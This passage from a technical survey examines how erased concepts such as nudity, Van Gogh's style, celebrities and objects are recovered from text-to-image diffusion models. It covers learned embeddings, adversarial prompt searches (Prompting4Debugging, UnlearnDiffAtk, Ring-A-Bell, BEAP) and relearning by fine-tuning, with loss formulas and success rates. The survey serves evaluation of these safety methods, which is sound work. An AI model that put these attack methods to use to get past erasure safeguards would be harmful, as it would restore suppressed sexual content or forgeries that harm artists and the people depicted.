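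Images made with learned embeddings scored higher than images that the original model made from the artist's name. The embedding was learned from six real paintings, whereas the original model was given only the name, and raters judged resemblance to real paintings, so the higher scores don't mean that erasure improved the model.

For objects, Pham and colleagues used the ten classes from the ESD paper, generated 500 images for each, and counted how often a standard image classifier's top prediction was the erased class. For celebrities, they used Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, and checked the images with GIPHY's celebrity detector. The table gives the average share of images that the classifier or detector recognised.

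| Method | Objects, by name | Objects, learned embedding | Celebrities, by name | Celebrities, learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.9% | not tested | 90.9% | not tested |
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.4% | 60.7% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Concept ablation | 0.04% | 45.5% | 1.9% | 76.6% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% | 4.8% | 67.1% |
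| Negative prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% | 44.7% | 73.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 23.0% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 72.3% |

The conference version reports that the object results rise from 13.68% to 68.8% "across all methods", but those averages cover only the four methods in its main table (ESD, UCE, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion). Over all seven methods, the rise is from 9.89% to 57.94%. The celebrity averages are also for those four methods, and they rise from 12.52% to 67.13%, compared with about 8.2% to 65.6% over all seven. The rise is large either way, but the four-method averages slightly overstate the attack's effect on objects.

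A method's erasure score on prompts that named the object was a poor guide to its resistance to Concept Inversion. Of the five methods that change the weights, concept ablation erased objects most completely on these prompts. Selective Amnesia erased them least, yet Concept Inversion recovered less from it than from any of the others.

The object results also suggest that recovery does not depend on the erasure method leaving most of the U-Net untouched, as ESD-x and UCE do. The ESD models for objects used ESD-u, which does change that part, and a learned embedding still recovered 60.1% on average.

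### Parachutes and golf balls

The 60.1% for ESD combines very different results. With the plain names, the classifier recognised no more than 0.8% of ESD's images in any class. The table shows the results with learned embeddings for ESD and three other methods that change the weights.

| Class | Original model, by name | ESD | UCE | Concept ablation | Forget-Me-Not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 96.2% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
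| Church | 79.6% | 87.4% | 82.2% | 72.6% | 0.0% |
| French horn | 99.3% | 81.6% | 99.4% | 66.6% | 59.0% |
| Gas pump | 76.6% | 73.8% | 73.0% | 31.2% | 80.4% |
| Chain saw | 68.6% | 64.0% | 43.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| Tench (a fish) | 79.6% | 59.7% | 20.6% | 29.4% | 60.6% |
| Garbage truck | 83.2% | 57.0% | 89.6% | 79.4% | 69.6% |
| English springer (a dog) | 93.6% | 48.2% | 69.6% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Golf ball | 96.2% | 28.6% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 74.4% |
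| Cassette player | 6.4% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% | 8.8% |

Parachutes came back almost completely after ESD, at 94.2%, compared with 96.2% for the original model. Golf balls reached only 28.6%, although the original model draws them just as reliably as parachutes. The 60.1% average alone could give the false impression that ESD weakens every object by a similar amount.

The cassette player distorts the average in the other direction. Its 6.2% is low because the classifier recognised a cassette player in only 6.4% of the original model's images, so there was hardly anything to recover. The learned embedding brought five classes (parachutes, churches, gas pumps, chain saws and cassette players) to within five points of the original model's rate or above it. ESD made a lasting difference mainly for golf balls and springers, and a moderate one for tench, garbage trucks and French horns.

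It is not clear why golf balls were so hard to recover. They were also hard to recover after UCE and concept ablation, which suggests that the reason involves the object or the search and not only ESD. But chain saws were easy to recover after ESD and hard to recover after concept ablation, so the object isn't the whole explanation. A low score may also just mean that the search found a poor embedding. Each score is best read as a minimum, since a different search could find a better embedding.

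Even 28.6% would be a serious failure for someone who needs the concept to stay erased, because an attacker can generate many images and keep the good ones. If each image independently has a 28.6% chance of showing a golf ball, ten images contain at least one golf ball about 97% of the time. Whether to measure the average image or the best of ten depends on what the developer is worried about. The best of ten is the right measure for an artist who objects to even one convincing forgery.

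### Nudity detections

Pham and colleagues tested nudity with the I2P prompts and a nudity detector. They first ran the original model on all 4,703 prompts and kept the 382 images in which the detector found exposed body parts. They used these images as the examples for the search, then put the learned word in front of every I2P prompt and ran the erased models again.

The average count was 99.75 for the original model, 26.21 for the erased models and 170.93 for the erased models with the learned word. These figures seem to be averages over the detector's eight body-part categories, because eight times 99.75 is 798, close to the 796 that the ESD team reported for the original model on the same prompts. With the learned word, the count rose from 12.5 to 252.63 for concept ablation and from 1.88 to 52.13 for Forget-Me-Not, but only from 2.5 to 5 for Selective Amnesia.

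The original model received the I2P prompts unchanged, while the erased models received the same prompts plus a word trained on images with detected nudity. The jump past the original model therefore doesn't show that the erased models had become more prone to nudity. However, the results do show that erasure no longer had much effect once the word was added, except with Selective Amnesia.

### What resistance cost

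Schramowski and colleagues defined four settings for Safe Latent Diffusion, from weak to maximum. Pham and colleagues counteracted the weak, medium and strong settings under most circumstances, but found the maximum setting the most difficult to counteract. They point out that this setting can completely change what an image depicts, so it may prevent a Van Gogh by replacing the requested picture with a different one.

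Schramowski and colleagues had seen this trade-off. They aimed to remove unsafe content while changing as little as possible, and they wrote that the maximum setting probably departs from that goal and often alters images as much as a negative prompt does. But when they showed people images for a general set of prompts, 63.6% judged those made at the maximum setting to be at least as good as the original model's. The setting may degrade images only slightly for ordinary requests but much more for requests near the suppressed concept, which are the ones an attacker makes.

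Other models may have resisted recovery because erasure damaged their image generation in general, which would not count as successful erasure. Forget-Me-Not kept recovery of churches, springers and chain saws at or near zero, but Pham and colleagues found that its models were also bad at generating unrelated images. Selective Amnesia's nudity model also performed worse on unrelated concepts. Some of the more resistant models produced images with visible defects when asked for a painting in Van Gogh's style. Pham and colleagues summarized these results on a conference slide as "Robust but with a cost".

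### Filtering the input

Pham and colleagues think that the methods work as input filters. They explain this with probabilities. Let $x$ be an image of the concept and $y$ an input to the model. The chance of ever producing the image is the sum over all inputs:

$$P_\theta(x) = \sum_y P_\theta(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

An erasure method lowers $P_\theta(x \mid y)$, the probability of generating image $x$ from input $y$, when $y$ is "Van Gogh" or something close to it. Other inputs roughly keep their old probabilities. Real removal would lower the total probability over all inputs, but nobody can calculate that sum because there are far too many possible inputs. Embeddings learned on an erased model reportedly work on the original model too, which supports the explanation that erasure only filters inputs.

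Pham, Marshall and colleagues tested the idea more directly in their next paper, *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024), by restricting the search to embeddings at set distances from the one for "Van Gogh". They measured distance by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The original model produced images in his style for embeddings across a wide range of distances. The ESD model no longer did so for embeddings close to the name, but still did for many further away. This is what one would expect from a filter that blocks only fairly nearby embeddings.

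They also built a toy model that drew handwritten digits from a "prompt" of only eight numbers. They erased the digit zero by training the model to draw other digits when asked for it, and then tried every prompt on a grid with five possible values for each number, which makes 5⁸, or 390,625, prompts. Some of these still produced a zero with very high probability. Because the search covered the whole grid, the result doesn't depend on a clever attack. But a model of digits is much simpler than Stable Diffusion, so the toy experiment is best taken as an illustration.

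### A test for erasure methods

Pham and colleagues recommended that makers of erasure methods test them with Concept Inversion as well as with prompts. Chinmay Hegde, who led the research, went further in an NYU Tandon press release, saying that once a model has reliably learned a concept, it is "virtually impossible" to remove it fully. The evidence supports the narrower claim that none of the seven methods available in September 2023 removed concepts fully. Most of the few cases where a concept was not recovered involved damaged models.

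Pham and colleagues developed the test further in the 2024 paper with Diverse Inversion, a procedure that learns 100 embeddings for a concept, spread evenly over five ranges of similarity to its name. They generate an image from each embedding and one from the name itself, measure with CLIP how closely each image matches the concept, and take the highest score. One successful embedding is therefore enough to expose a weak erasure, which avoids the problem with averages in the golf ball example. The test is limited because they learn the embeddings on the original model, while a real attacker would learn them on the erased one, after seeing how its makers had changed it.

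Later researchers have mostly used the simpler attack, which they often call CCE after the title of the 2023 paper. They run it much as Pham and colleagues did for nudity. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), for example, learns a new embedding for each erased model and places it in front of the test prompts. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) uses CCE alongside two attacks that search for adversarial prompts, and notes that continuous embeddings offer a larger and more flexible search space than text.

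A learned embedding can bring back a concept that prompt attacks rarely recover, so testing only with prompts can make erasure look much more complete than it is. *BARRIER* (2026) includes results for AdvUnlearn, an erasure method trained to withstand adversarial prompts. Two prompt attacks brought back nudity for 3.4% and 0% of the test prompts, while Concept Inversion, which learns an embedding, brought it back for 66.31%.

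*M-ErasureBench* measures how much recovery depends on having the erased model's weights. In it, Weng, Liao and colleagues erased ten everyday classes, such as airplanes and cats, and learned a separate embedding from each reference picture. They then measured how often an object detector found the erased object in the generated images. The original model, prompted with the object's name, scored 96.1%.

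| Prompt or embedding | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |

Receler, which includes adversarial training, resisted the attack better than ESD and UCE but was not safe. An attacker who has to learn the embedding on the original model recovers much less. However, when Weng and colleagues added slight random noise to the reference pictures before learning embeddings on the original model, recovery rose to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE. Keeping the erased weights private therefore helps, but it doesn't stop the attack on those two methods. These results call for some caution because each embedding was learned from a single picture and may carry over some of its content.

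Concept Inversion still has to go through the model's text input. *VisualErase* (2026) describes how attacks progressed from prompt searches to learned embeddings and then to methods that use no text. *TINA+* (2026) presents a text-free method that starts from a picture of the concept, and reports that it recovers erased concepts from newer models on which text-based attacks work poorly or not at all. A model can therefore pass a Concept Inversion test and still generate the concept.

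## Can ordinary text prompts bring it back?

Someone who can only type prompts cannot use Concept Inversion. They can recover an erased concept only if some prompt produces it, and prompts can contain only the roughly 49,000 words and word pieces in CLIP's vocabulary.

Such text is hard to find because the search has to end on real words. A program can improve an embedding through tiny changes to its 768 numbers, but it can only replace a word like "golf" with another word, often a very different one. Trying every text is also impossible, since five word pieces alone can form about 3 × 10²³ sequences. A common compromise is to search among embeddings and round each one to the nearest vocabulary entry, but rounding can undo the improvement.

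The attacks all produce a prompt that anyone can type. They differ mainly in what the attacker needs to find that prompt. Some need the weights of both the erased and the original model, and some need neither.

### Prompting4Debugging: copying the original model's predictions

Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting4Debugging*, assume that the attacker has both models. They start from a prompt that makes the original model draw the concept, for example a car. The original model generates the picture, and the program adds noise to it and runs both networks on the result. The original network receives the starting prompt $c$, and the erased network receives a candidate text $c'$. The search looks for the $c'$ that minimises

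$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{P4D}} = \lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, c', t)\rVert_2^2$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the erased ones. Both stay fixed. If the two predictions agree at every step, the two models should draw much the same picture. In the running Van Gogh example, the search would look for text that moves the erased model's prediction from 0.10 back to 0.30.

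To produce a prompt made of real words, the program keeps an adjustable embedding for each word piece and rounds it to the nearest vocabulary entry before every prediction. It calculates the correction for the rounded embedding but applies it to the unrounded one, so small corrections can add up until a different entry is nearest and that word piece changes. One variant of the attack, P4D-N, writes a new prompt, while the other, P4D-K, keeps the starting prompt and inserts word pieces from the search at regular intervals.

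Chin and colleagues tested only prompts on which the erasure had worked. They kept a prompt if at least one of three images from the original model showed the concept and none of three from the erased model did. For ESD, this left 361 of 854 nudity prompts, 91 of 731 car prompts and 200 of 305 French-horn prompts. Because of this selection, the rate at which the concept appeared before the attack is zero. After the attack, they counted a prompt as broken if a detector found the concept in any of three new images.

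| Search against ESD | Nudity | Car | French horn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word pieces inserted | 14.13% | 22.71% | 18.85% |
| Embeddings without rounding, inserted | 27.68% | 41.54% | 30.14% |
| P4D-N (new prompt) | 50.65% | 40.42% | 62.62% |
| P4D-K (inserted pieces) | 47.19% | 34.87% | 29.50% |
| Either P4D variant succeeds | 66.58% | 56.64% | 72.74% |

The last row is the headline result, and it gives the attacker two attempts per prompt. Extra attempts help a good deal. When Chin and colleagues ran P4D-N at three different prompt lengths and counted a nudity prompt as broken if any of them worked, the rate on ESD reached 77.91%. (None of the three headline percentages corresponds to a whole number of prompts, so they may be averages.)

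Detector mistakes explain little of this. People checked the flagged images from P4D-N and judged 6.7% of the nudity detections, 5.7% of the cars and 11.2% of the French horns to be false alarms. The prompts also often worked with different starting noise. An average P4D-N nudity prompt succeeded on ESD in about seven of ten new draws.

Unrounded embeddings did worse than real words on nudity and French horns, which is odd. Every text has an embedding, so the best embedding can't be worse than the best text. The embedding search must have stopped at poor solutions, so its scores reflect the limits of that search more than what embeddings can do.

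The same attack worked on methods that steer generation without changing the weights. It succeeded on 52.66% of the filtered nudity prompts against Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting and 40.98% against negative prompts, although the negative-prompt test used Stable Diffusion 2.0. Switching the steering off during the search and on again for the test raised P4D-N's success rate against Safe Latent Diffusion's maximum setting from 25.67% to 40.98%. Chin and colleagues compare this to a known problem in image classification, where some defences look strong only because they obstruct the attacker's search.

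### UnlearnDiffAtk: searching without the original model

Prompting4Debugging needs the original model, so it would fail if a developer erased a concept before release and published only the erased model. In *To Generate or Not?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) introduce UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that needs the erased weights and a picture of the concept, but not the original model.

It relies on the fact that a diffusion model can also classify images. Take a picture of a church, add noise to it, and measure how well the model predicts the noise under different captions. A caption that fits the picture should give a smaller error. Write $E(c)$ for the average error under caption $c$:

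$$E(c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

The probability of the image given the caption is roughly proportional to $\exp(-E(c))$. If every caption is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $c_i$ is the right caption for image $x$:

$$p_\theta(c_i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-E(c_i))}{\sum_j \exp(-E(c_j))} = \frac{1}{\sum_j \exp\left(E(c_i) - E(c_j)\right)}$$

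Suppose a diffusion classifier has only two captions to choose from, "church" with an error of 1 and "parachute" with an error of 3. It then gives "church" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 88%.

The attack takes a target image that shows the erased concept and looks for the text $c'$ with the highest probability under the erased weights. That means making the sum in the last denominator small:

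$$\min_{c'} \sum_j \exp\left(E(c') - E(c_j)\right)$$

Calculating this sum directly would be slow, and it isn't clear which other captions $c_j$ to include. Zhang and colleagues get rid of them with an inequality that follows from the convexity of the exponential function:

$$\exp\left(E(c') - E(c_j)\right) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\left(2E(c')\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\left(-2E(c_j)\right)$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $c'$, and it shrinks whenever $E(c')$ shrinks. This leaves the final loss:

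$$\min_{c'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t^{\text{target}}, c', t)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Minimising an upper bound doesn't always minimise the quantity it bounds. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues show that with only two captions the same loss follows without the bound. The result holds for any number of captions, because the factor $\exp(E(c'))$ can be taken outside the sum over captions other than $c'$, so lowering $E(c')$ raises the probability of $c'$.

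The final loss is the same as in textual inversion, but the search has to produce real text and works from a single picture. UnlearnDiffAtk keeps the user's prompt and puts a few word pieces in front of it. Of the four positions Zhang and colleagues tried on nudity, this one worked best, at 76.05% compared with 66.90% at the end of the prompt. This is probably because each word piece in CLIP affects only itself and the pieces after it, so an addition at the front can change the embedding of the whole prompt.

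Chin and colleagues had tried nearly the same loss as a baseline, replacing the whole prompt with new text, but it succeeded on only 26.59% of the ESD nudity prompts. An attack's success evidently depends on more than its loss.

The best-known result for UnlearnDiffAtk is its 76.05% success rate against ESD. On 142 nudity prompts from I2P, ESD failed on 29 (20.42%) without any attack and on 108 (76.05%) with it. Zhang and colleagues count the 29 prompts that needed no attack as successes, so the attack itself succeeded on 79 of the 113 prompts where the erasure had held, or about 70%. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) list the same 20.42% and 76.05% for ESD in *AEGIS*.

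Random word pieces achieved much of that without an optimised search. Given as many tries as the search had steps, they brought the total to 82 prompts, compared with 99 for Prompting4Debugging. Optimisation helps, but the erasure was weak enough that random word pieces recovered nudity on nearly half of the prompts it had previously blocked.

For objects, Zhang and colleagues used 50 prompts per class, written by GPT-4, and checked the images with a standard classifier. The table shows the share of prompts that produced the erased object.

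| Erased class | ESD, no attack | ESD, Prompting4Debugging | ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk | Forget-Me-Not, no attack | Forget-Me-Not, UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 14% | 56% | 60% | 52% | 96% |
| Parachute | 4% | 48% | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| Tench | 2% | 28% | 36% | 42% | 100% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 20% | 24% | 40% | 98% |

Churches and parachutes were the easiest objects to recover from ESD, as they were with learned embeddings. The attack failed to recover garbage trucks on 38 of the 50 prompts, so text attacks of this kind don't recover everything. The high rates for Forget-Me-Not overstate the attack's effect, because its models already drew the erased object for 40% to 52% of the prompts before the attack.

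The target image doesn't have to come from the original model. When Zhang and colleagues used pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 against an ESD model made from version 1.4, the attack's success rate stayed at 60% for churches and fell only from 76.05% to 73.94% for nudity. They also show two examples in which a picture from the internet was enough. So withholding the original model would do little to stop this attack if the attacker has the erased model's weights.

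### Van Gogh on 50 prompts

Zhang and colleagues took 50 prompts for paintings in Van Gogh's style and added three word pieces, found by search, to the start of each. They trained a classifier on WikiArt paintings to sort images into 129 styles, and recorded whether Van Gogh ranked first or in the top three. The table converts their percentages to numbers of prompts.

| Erasure method | Ranked first, no attack | Ranked first, attacked | In top three, no attack | In top three, attacked |
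|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 1 | 16 | 8 | 38 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 5 | 28 | 16 | 45 |
| Concept ablation | 6 | 38 or 39 | 26 | 46 |
| UCE | 31 | 47 | 39 | 50 |

(The first-place rate for concept ablation under attack is 77%, which 50 prompts can't produce. It probably stands for 38 or 39.)

After ESD was used to erase Van Gogh's style, attacks brought it back for 16 of 50 prompts if Van Gogh must rank first, and for 38 if a top-three place is enough. Zhang and colleagues think requiring first place is too strict, and for an artist worried about imitation they are probably right, since a buyer won't compare a painting with 128 alternatives. But an image that merely resembles the work of Van Gogh's contemporaries may also get a top-three place. Neither count is clearly correct, and a few human raters would have helped.

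Concept ablation did much worse than ESD. Without any attack, it kept Van Gogh out of first place on 44 prompts, but he was in the top three on 26. A plausible explanation, which this experiment did not test, is that text has less distance to make up after ablation. In the running example, it has to get back to 0.30 from a target of 0.27 for ablation and 0.10 for ESD.

UCE had barely erased the style. Even without an attack, its model produced images with Van Gogh as the top-ranked style for 31 of the 50 prompts, so most of the 47 under attack were not caused by the attack. Counting only the prompts on which each erasure had worked without an attack, UnlearnDiffAtk brought Van Gogh to first place on 15 of 49 for ESD, about three quarters of 44 for concept ablation and 16 of 19 for UCE. ESD is still the strongest of the three by this measure, and the UCE figure is based on very few prompts.

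Zhang and colleagues left UCE out of their nudity test because they couldn't reproduce its nudity erasure. *CE-SDWV* (2025), which presents a rival erasure method, reports a 79.58% success rate for UnlearnDiffAtk against UCE's nudity erasure.

### Ring-A-Bell: adding the concept in text space

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, search without using the erased model at all. They need only a text encoder such as CLIP. Their attack first builds a direction that stands for the concept, from pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain it. For Van Gogh, one pair might be a harbour painted in his style and a painting of the same harbour with no style named. With $f$ for the text encoder, $P_i^{c}$ for the prompt with the concept and $P_i^{\text{no}\,c}$ for the prompt without it, the direction is the average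 difference over $N$ pairs:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(P_i^{c}) - f(P_i^{\text{no}\,c})\right]$$

Averaging over many pairs should remove the harbour and leave what the pairs have in common. The attack then adds this direction to the embedding of an ordinary prompt $P$, with a strength $\lambda$, and looks for real text whose embedding is as close as possible to the result:

$$\min_{\hat{P}}\; \lVert f(\hat{P}) - \left(f(P) + \lambda\,\hat{c}\right)\rVert^2$$

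Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the direction for Van Gogh was (0.5, −0.1) and the prompt for a vase of flowers was (0.2, 0.6). At $\lambda = 3$ the target is (0.2, 0.6) + 3 × (0.5, −0.1) = (1.7, 0.3), and the search looks for text whose CLIP embedding is near that point. Hsu and colleagues search with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random texts, keeps those closest to the target, mixes and mutates them, and repeats.

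Neither formula contains the U-Net, the part that ESD, concept ablation and UCE change, so an attacker can prepare the prompts without running the erased model.

Hsu and colleagues tested 95 nudity prompts from I2P, generating one image for each. ESD failed on 12 of them (12.63%) before the attack and on 34 (35.79%) after it. When they counted a prompt as broken if any of three attack settings worked, the number rose to 53 (55.79%). Safe Latent Diffusion's failure rate at its maximum setting rose from 2.11% to 42.11%, and to 57.89% when success at any of the three attack settings counted. The paper also reports failure rates of 68% to 97% for concept ablation and Forget-Me-Not, but Hsu and colleagues say neither method removes nudity effectively. The concept-ablation model failed on more of the unmodified prompts than the original model did.

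The attack also raised the original model's rate, from 52.63% to 93.68%. Part of the effect therefore comes from prompting more strongly for the concept, which would raise the rate on any model that hadn't lost the concept completely. The claim that the erasure is permanent still fails, but the gain of 22 prompts on ESD doesn't come only from hidden gaps in the erasure.

The search method also mattered. With the same target, a gradient-based search with rounding broke ESD on only 11.58% of prompts, slightly below the rate for unmodified prompts, while the genetic algorithm broke it on 35.79%. Because the improvement came from a better way of finding words, scores for text attacks, like those for learned embeddings, are best read as minimums.

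### Transfer between models, and time per prompt

A prompt that works on one erased model often works on others, but how often depends on which model it was found for. Chin and colleagues tested nudity prompts that P4D-N had found for ESD against other defences. The prompts worked against Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting in 94.90% of cases and against negative prompting in 62.24%. Prompts found for Safe Latent Diffusion at that setting worked against ESD in only 17.78% of cases. An attacker who doesn't know which defence is in place would therefore do better to search for prompts using ESD.

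The original model produced nudity for 81.12% of the prompts found on ESD, so nearly a fifth worked on the erased model but not on the original. Those prompts apparently exploit something specific to the erased weights, and a developer who tested only prompts that work on the original model would miss them.

Prompts also worked on models with different weights and training data. Chin and colleagues took the P4D-K prompts that beat all four defences and tried them on newer systems without these erasure methods. The prompts succeeded 56.14% of the time on SDXL, a larger member of the Stable Diffusion family, 30.70% on Midjourney and 8.77% on DALL·E 3. Zhang and colleagues tried the nudity prompts they had made for ESD on Forget-Me-Not models. These succeeded 81.69% of the time on the model built from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 39.44% on the one built from version 2.0, whose makers had filtered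 its training data.

The searches are slow but feasible. Chin and colleagues report that Prompting4Debugging takes 20 to 30 minutes per prompt on two workstation GPUs. Zhang and colleagues timed it and UnlearnDiffAtk on a single, larger GPU. On Van Gogh, Prompting4Debugging took 50.79 minutes per prompt and UnlearnDiffAtk took 38.87, so attacking all 50 prompts with UnlearnDiffAtk takes about 32 hours. On objects, the times were 43.65 and 31.32 minutes. UnlearnDiffAtk is faster because it runs one diffusion model instead of two.

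Searching for prompts without access to the model's weights used to be much slower. Chin and colleagues adapted an earlier black-box method, Advprompt, which took three to five hours per prompt. In ten attempts each against nudity erased with ESD, Advprompt succeeded once and P4D-N nine times. On French horns, Advprompt succeeded three times and P4D-N four.

### Searches that only query the model

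*Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) presents BEAP, an attack that uses a language model to search for prompts that bring back an erased concept. The attacker knows which concept is missing and can submit prompts and see images, but has no other access to the model. The language model writes ten rewordings of a starting prompt, and the attacker submits them to the erased model. Separate programs score each image for the presence of the concept, its match to the starting prompt and its visual quality. The language model receives the scores and writes ten more rewordings, up to a limit of 100 images per starting prompt.

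BEAP also gives the language model a list of common English words that lie close to the concept in text space. It finds these words using the same kind of averaged difference as Ring-A-Bell, but with a separately obtained text encoder, so the attacker doesn't need to know which encoder the erased model uses.

Komaei Koma and colleagues tested the 200 I2P prompts with the highest nudity scores and judged the final images with a detector they had not used in the search. The table gives the share of prompts for which that detector found nudity. SPM is an erasure method that attaches a small adapter to the model.

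| Erasure method | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | BEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 6% | 32% | 60% | 99% |
| ESD | 46% | 55% | 61% | 95% |
| MACE | 12% | 2% | 22% | 97% |
| SPM | 46% | 60% | 68% | 99% |
| Receler | 26% | 61% | 70% | 99% |

The original model scored 50% on these prompts without an attack. By this detector, ESD and SPM, at 46%, had hardly erased anything, so their results under attack are weak evidence of recovery. BEAP undid nearly all of the large reductions in nudity that UCE and MACE had achieved. *M-ErasureBench* warns that text-driven attacks lose effectiveness on models trained against adversarial prompts, but BEAP recovered nudity on 99% of prompts with Receler, which includes such training.

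BEAP's success rates reflect the number of attempts as well as the quality of its search. The no-attack column gives the erased model one try per prompt, while BEAP gets up to 100 and used about 32 on average, counting failed searches as 100. A fair control would be 100 ordinary rewordings with no feedback, but the comparison doesn't include one. Still, a real attacker can also try 100 times unless the service limits them. Requiring good image quality and a close match to the starting prompt lowers BEAP's success rates to between 28% for UCE and 72% for SPM.

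In a smaller but cleaner test, Komaei Koma and colleagues had a language model write 50 prompts containing the words "golf ball". The model erased with Receler drew a golf ball for none of them. Ring-A-Bell brought golf balls back for 4 prompts, and BEAP for 46. Without the list of related words, BEAP still succeeded on 43, so most of its success came from rewording and feedback. The UCE model drew golf balls for 44 of the 50 prompts before any attack. UCE's makers had found erased objects in only 2.6% of their images, so golf balls may have been poorly erased from this copy.

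BEAP's prompts are also harder to filter than the earlier ones because they are readable English. A gibberish detector flagged all of Ring-A-Bell's prompts and 26% of BEAP's, but it also flagged 51% of the original I2P prompts, which suggests it is a crude tool. Readability matters when a company runs an erased model behind a website and hopes to catch attacks by their strange wording, but not when someone runs a checkpoint on their own computer, where nobody filters the prompts.

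*PLA* (2025), another black-box attack, reports getting past prompt filters and image checkers around ordinary models, which doesn't test whether an erasure has worked. *ZIUM* (Yook, Jhun and colleagues, 2025) does attack erased models, and reports success rates at least 22.6 percentage points higher on average than earlier attacks. It turns a picture of the concept into an embedding and tunes the conversion using the erased model's noise predictions. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists ZIUM among the query-only attacks, but ZIUM needs the model's weights for tuning and feeds in embeddings that nobody could type as a prompt.

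Deng and colleagues also point out that existing attacks assume the attacker knows which concept to recover. A developer might not disclose this, for instance when the erased concepts are people who asked for their likeness to be removed. Their program, TRACER, compares the erased weights with the original ones and ranks the words in a large vocabulary by how well they account for the changes. It takes seconds and generates no images. Unlike UnlearnDiffAtk, TRACER needs the original weights, so it would not work if the developer had never published them.

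## How much fine-tuning does it take to undo an erasure?

Pham and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their tests because they considered it a trivial way to bring back a concept. But many people download Stable Diffusion to fine-tune it. Hobbyists train it on pictures of their dog or a favourite comic, often with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights fixed. If such training undoes an erasure, the erasure offers little protection, even against users who aren't trying to undo it.

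Researchers have tested both deliberate and accidental recovery. In relearning, an attacker trains the erased checkpoint to produce the concept again, using pictures of it or the original model's predictions. The useful measurement is how little training this takes. In concept resurgence, the concept comes back after somebody trains the checkpoint only on images of other things, so any recovery is surprising.

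### Relearning objects and styles

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tried two relearning methods on ESD and UCE models with an object or a painting style erased. One was DreamBooth, a popular way to teach an image generator a particular subject from a few pictures. It changes the weights to lower the sum of two errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{inst}}, t)\rVert_2^2\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z'_t, c_{\text{class}}, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

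The first term is the same as in Concept Inversion, except that the attacker adjusts the weights instead of an embedding. For an erased church, $z_t$ would come from pictures of churches and the caption $c_{\text{inst}}$ would contain a made-up word. The second term uses pictures $z'_t$ of a broader class, such as buildings, with an ordinary caption, so that the model can still generate other buildings.

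The other method runs ESD in reverse. Its target is

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c^*, t) + \gamma\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right)$$

where $c$ names the erased concept and $c^*$ a broader one. ESD subtracts the difference that the name makes, and this method adds it. In the running example, with a plain painting as the broader concept for Van Gogh, the target at $\gamma = 1$ is 0.27 + (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.37.

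Liu and Zhang at one point describe these predictions as the erased model's own, but that would not work on an ESD model. Such a model predicts 0.10 when given the name and 0.20 with no prompt, so adding the difference would push the image further from Van Gogh. The paper's notation also suggests that the predictions come from the original weights.

The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the erased object, in per cent.

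| Class | Original model | ESD, erased | ESD, reverse training | ESD, DreamBooth | UCE, erased | UCE, reverse training | UCE, DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain saw | 77.3 | 0.0 | 78.3 | 54.3 | 0.0 | 43.0 | 98.5 |
| Church | 77.0 | 4.8 | 74.5 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
| Golf ball | 93.3 | 0.0 | 95.3 | 33.8 | 68.5 | 90.5 | 15.0 |
| Parachute | 93.0 | 0.0 | 89.8 | 80.0 | 0.9 | 50.8 | 80.0 |
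| Tench | 68.0 | 0.0 | 72.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 29.5 |
| Average of ten classes | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

Reverse training undid ESD completely on average. Even golf balls, which a learned embedding had recovered in only 28.6% of images, returned to 95.3%. It worked less well on UCE, possibly because UCE makes a different kind of change. (The text of the paper gives 59.03% for reverse training on UCE, but the results for the ten objects average 48.8%.)

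DreamBooth was less reliable. UCE had barely erased golf balls, and DreamBooth then cut their rate from 68.5% to 15%, so training on a handful of pictures can evidently damage a concept as well as restore one.

Reverse training needed about 200 steps and DreamBooth 500. On a single gaming graphics card, Liu and Zhang timed reverse training at roughly six minutes and DreamBooth at roughly four.
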